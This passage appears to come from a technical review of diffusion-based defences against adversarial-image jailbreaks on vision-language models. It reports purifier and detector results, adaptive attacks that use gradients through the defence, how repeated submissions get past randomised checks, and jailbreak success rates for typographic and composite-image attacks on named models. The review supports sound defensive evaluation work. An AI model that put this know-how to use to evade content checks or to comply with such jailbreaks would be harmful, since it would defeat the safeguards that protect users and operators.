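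Newer adversarial images may transfer better than older ones. UltraBreak, the method from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimises a pattern to elicit a harmful meaning rather than exact words, using image transformations and regularisation. A pattern that has to survive transformations may also survive denoising better than ordinary speckle, which would make the shift CIDER measures smaller. Nobody seems to have tested CIDER on such images.

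The closest evidence comes from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of purifiers. It tested a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open multimodal model. The agent looks at a web page with five product photos and picks the product that matches a request. The attacker owns one of the wrong products and alters its photo, by up to 64/255, so that the agent picks that product. The requests are harmless, and the study includes no detectors.

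The main purifier, DC-4, is a fast version of an earlier design called Divide-and-Conquer. It adds noise up to t* = 0.4 in the 15% of the page that most strongly activates the model's image encoder, and up to t* = 0.2 elsewhere. It then denoises in four steps, compared with 200 in the official version. It processes the page in overlapping tiles to keep the full resolution. The agent bases its choice on the combined results from four purified copies.

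The table gives the share of pages on which the agent still picked the right product. An unaware attacker has the agent's weights but doesn't know the defence. An aware attacker optimises through the defence as well.

| Defence | Accuracy lost without an attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| DC-4+ (more noise outside the 15%) | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
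| Diffusion at a fixed t* = 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
| Added noise, no denoising | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |

Against the unaware attacker, DC-4 kept more than twice the accuracy of JPEG compression, and the two reduced performance on ordinary pages equally. This is better evidence for diffusion than CIDER's comparison with non-local means, a simple filter that did nearly as well as diffusion. The gap between DC-4 and JPEG may be partly because Lin and colleagues optimised some of their images to survive compression, resizing, blur and small amounts of noise. The attacker also had the agent's weights, unlike someone transferring an image from another model.

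Processing an image before it reaches the model can also weaken an attack. Lin and colleagues halved the photos' resolution, compressed them and enlarged them again, as a website might. Smooth perturbations that had worked on 41 of 60 pages then worked on only 2. Perturbations optimised to survive such processing still worked on 31 pages, down from 37. Many reused jailbreak images may therefore stop working after being shared a few times, whatever detector the service runs.

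DiffCAP did much worse than DC-4. It scored 30.0% on all 60 pages against the unaware attacker. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 43 pages, so at most 28.3% were correct. DiffCAP stops adding noise when the image's embedding settles, and these perturbations seem to have let the embedding settle too early. A fixed noise level of t* = 0.048 scored about the same, 33.3%, while t* = 0.175 scored 75.0%.

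SSNI's weak result is more directly relevant to detection. SSNI sets each tile's noise level from the expected perturbation score, the statistic that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used to detect attacks on classifiers. If this score reliably detected these attacks, the noise level should have risen sharply on the altered photo. With smooth perturbations, the noise level rose by about 1%, even though the perturbation budget was sixteen times the one at which the original detector separated attacked and natural images almost perfectly.

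Lin and colleagues conclude that SSNI treats a smooth perturbation as ordinary picture content. The original detector measures distance with a trained network, so it might still detect differences that SSNI's noise level doesn't reflect. Even so, its excellent results on standard attacks may not extend to smooth ones.

A purifier can also restore the right decision while leaving most of the perturbation in place. After DC-4, a median of 91% of the smooth perturbations' energy remained in the product photo, so a detector that compared pixels before and after purification would have picked up little of the attack. CIDER compares embeddings, which could still have changed a lot, but nobody has measured that.

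### Attackers who know the defence

Xu and colleagues report no test of CIDER against an attack designed to evade it, and no later test of that kind seems to have appeared. Wang and colleagues report no such test of DiffPure-VLM. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend by June 2026. They also report that no attacker had yet optimised an attack through any of the four diffusion-based defences in their survey.

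This is limited evidence, because three of the four defences protect text classifiers and the survey doesn't include CIDER in the four. It also shows only that researchers haven't published such attacks, not that the defences have withstood them.

MirrorCheck does include an adaptive test, but on only ten image pairs. Fu and colleagues attacked DiffCAP using gradients that don't account for the purifier. In tests on classifiers, this shortcut greatly overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Fu and colleagues argue that earlier purifiers failed against informed attackers mainly because of the generative models they used, and that diffusion models are a promising remedy because of their quality and randomness. But in the classifier tests, much of the apparent benefit of randomness disappeared once the attacks improved.

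The best available evidence for multimodal models comes from Lin and colleagues' test with an aware attacker. Like the strongest attacks on classifiers, the attack program computed exact gradients through every denoising step, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. It used the shortcut only for JPEG, which rounds values and so has no useful gradient. At each of 60 attack steps, it averaged over two random noise draws. It made two images for each page, one with an unrestricted perturbation and one with a smooth perturbation. The final score counts whichever image was most damaging among these two and the unaware attacker's.

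JPEG compression and added noise lost most of their protection. DC-4 lost 30 points, repeating the pattern from classifiers, but the model still made the right choice on 57.5% of the 60 pages (95% interval 45% to 70%). DC-4+ lost only 8 points, so extra noise may help considerably against an informed attacker, though it loses about two more points on ordinary pages.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are upper limits. On 20 pages, they increased the number of attack steps from 60 to 180 and added a restart. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, so 60 steps were too few to find the strongest attacks. DC-4 fell only from 97.5% to 95%, but they don't explain why it started at 97.5% on these pages when it scored 57.5% on all 60 pages. The longer run may have covered only one of the perturbations used for the main score. They don't report a longer attack on DC-4+,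 so its score of 80.8% is less reliable than it appears.

Lin and colleagues also varied the budget on ten pages. A good attack should do at least as well with a larger budget. DC-4 scored 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The small rise from 8/255 to 24/255 could be due to chance, but ten pages are too few to rule out that the optimisation was working poorly.

For screening, the study shows that exact gradients through a diffusion model are practical to compute when attacking a recent multimodal model, and that using them changes the result a great deal. It doesn't show how well the same attacker would do against CIDER, where the attack must keep the shift CIDER measures small instead of surviving the purifier. It also doesn't show how well a jailbreak would work, since the model can pick the wrong product by outputting a single digit, while a jailbreak requires a long answer.

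### Repeated attempts

If a check adds random noise, the same submission can be refused once and accepted the next time. Suppose it misses a given attack 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of 20 submissions gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A check that looks 95% reliable on a single attempt therefore fails against most users who try 20 times. Running it several times on each submission helps. The table's middle column gives results for a system that refuses a submission when at least two of three runs raise an alarm, and the right-hand column for one that refuses when either of two runs does.

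| Submissions | One run | Two alarms out of three runs | Any alarm in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 13.5% | 4.9% |

Refusing an image if any run raises an alarm also produces more false alarms. If the false positive rate of one run is 5% and the runs are independent, using two runs raises it to 9.75%. Requiring alarms in two out of three runs lowers it to 0.7%, but only for images whose false alarms come from the random noise, and not for an image such as a scanned form that is flagged in every run.

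Missing 5% of attacks could likewise mean that every attack has a 5% chance of passing, or that 5% of attacks always pass and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same input. Xu and colleagues don't report repeated runs on the same input, so it isn't clear which case better describes CIDER's misses.

An attack succeeds only if it gets past the check and the model then complies. If 5% of attacks pass and the model gives a harmful answer to 60% of those, each attempt has a 3% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 46%.

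A service can limit the number of attempts by suspending an account after three refusals, which would leave the attacker a 14% chance of getting an image past the check before the suspension. But with a 5% false positive rate, the same rule would suspend about 7.5% of honest users who sent 20 images each, assuming independent errors. An attacker can also get more attempts by using several accounts.

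Fixing the random seed prevents an attacker from getting a different verdict by resubmitting the same file. If the program derives the noise from the file, though, changing one pixel produces new noise and another chance to pass. If the program uses the same noise for every image, tiny edits barely change the score, but the detector becomes deterministic, so an attacker who learns the seed no longer has to average over random runs.

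### Harm in readable text or depicted scenes

Xu and colleagues say CIDER's effect on jailbreaks without an optimised perturbation is uncertain. These attacks can be very effective. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tried four published kinds, none of which needs access to the model's weights, on 313 harmful requests and five models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The second row has two variants of the same attack.

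| What the image contains | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request as plain text (FigStep) | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| The request as disguised text (MML) | 81%, 83% | 2%, 0% | 90%, 41% | 96%, 95% | 78%, 39% |
| Parts of the request among unrelated pictures (CS-DJ) | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| A scene that supports an invented context (VisCo) | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

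The image contributed to these results. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the requests when they were sent alone, none when they were sent with a harmless unrelated image, and 28.4% when they were sent with a CS-DJ image. The other models showed the same pattern, with one exception on GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Most of these models therefore seem to have largely lost the weakness to blank images that Weng and colleagues found in older models, but attacks that use the image's content still work.

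Chen and colleagues didn't test a diffusion-based detector, but CIDER would probably do badly on all four kinds, because a faithful denoiser preserves both scenes and lettering, and the typed text is harmless. The protection in Yeon and colleagues' test probably came from garbled lettering, and any such protection would disappear with a better denoiser.

MirrorCheck might flag a picture made of twelve tiles, because a short description can't capture it and the regenerated image would probably differ from the original. But it would probably also flag a holiday collage or a page of product photos.

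Simple measures of image complexity don't help much. Chen and colleagues compared the tiles of CS-DJ images with ordinary photographs of the same size, and neither entropy nor compressed file size separated them reliably.

The cleanest comparison kept the request and layout fixed but replaced each image's generated scenes with scenes made for other requests. The attack's success rate fell by about 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and did not change significantly on the other four models. On at least one model, part of the attack's strength therefore comes from how the picture's content relates to the request, and a diffusion model that works well preserves that content.

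The success rates depend on the automatic judge, which agreed with human labels 80% of the time and differed from another company's model by up to 18 points. The large differences in the table are reliable, but the smaller ones may not be. To detect this kind of attack, a service would need to read the image and judge its content together with the request.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

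A test of a diffusion-based detector should start with ordinary, harmless questions about ordinary images, including screenshots, scanned forms and poor photographs. Testers should fix the detection threshold before the final test. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, they would need to test about 3,000 different harmless images without a false alarm.

The report should also state the image resolution. When Lin and colleagues shrank images to 256 by 256 pixels before purification, the agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell by 35.7 points. At full resolution, DC-4 lost 4.0 points when the agent voted over 20 purified copies and 10.8 points when it averaged over four. A detector that shrinks images might also lose small print and wrongly register the loss as a removed attack.

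Attack images and harmless images should go through identical processing. Otherwise, a detector could learn to recognise differences in padding or borders without recognising the attack. Chen and colleagues found that attack success on Gemma-3-4B differed by 19 points between two versions of a composite with different padding and borders.

The main test should use an attacker who tries to pass the check and obtain a harmful answer at the same time. An attempt should count as a success only if the same submission does both and the answer is based on the original image. The attack should use exact gradients through the denoiser and encoder, average over the random noise, and run for enough steps and restarts that adding more no longer improves it. It should cover smooth perturbations and budgets of 64/255 or more. Running the same attack with the detector switched off would show whether a low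 success rate is due to the detector or a weak attack.

A test also needs enough separate attack images. A detector that caught all of 20 independent attacks could still miss up to 14% of such attacks. The report should give results for each attack and not only an average. Liang and colleagues, for example, list the lowest score as well. The report should also include how often an attack gets past the detector within a set number of submissions.

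Several controls would show where the protection comes from. Testing the request alone, with a blank image, and with an unrelated photograph would show how the model behaves without an attack. Comparing the diffusion model with JPEG compression and non-local means, each with its own threshold set to give the same false positive rate, would show what the diffusion model adds. Lin and colleagues compared purifiers in a similar way, matching the accuracy lost on ordinary pages, then repeated their main tests against attackers unaware of the defence on new pages and a second model. No published evaluation of CIDER or MirrorCheck has combined these controls with a jailbreak attacker who knows about the defence.
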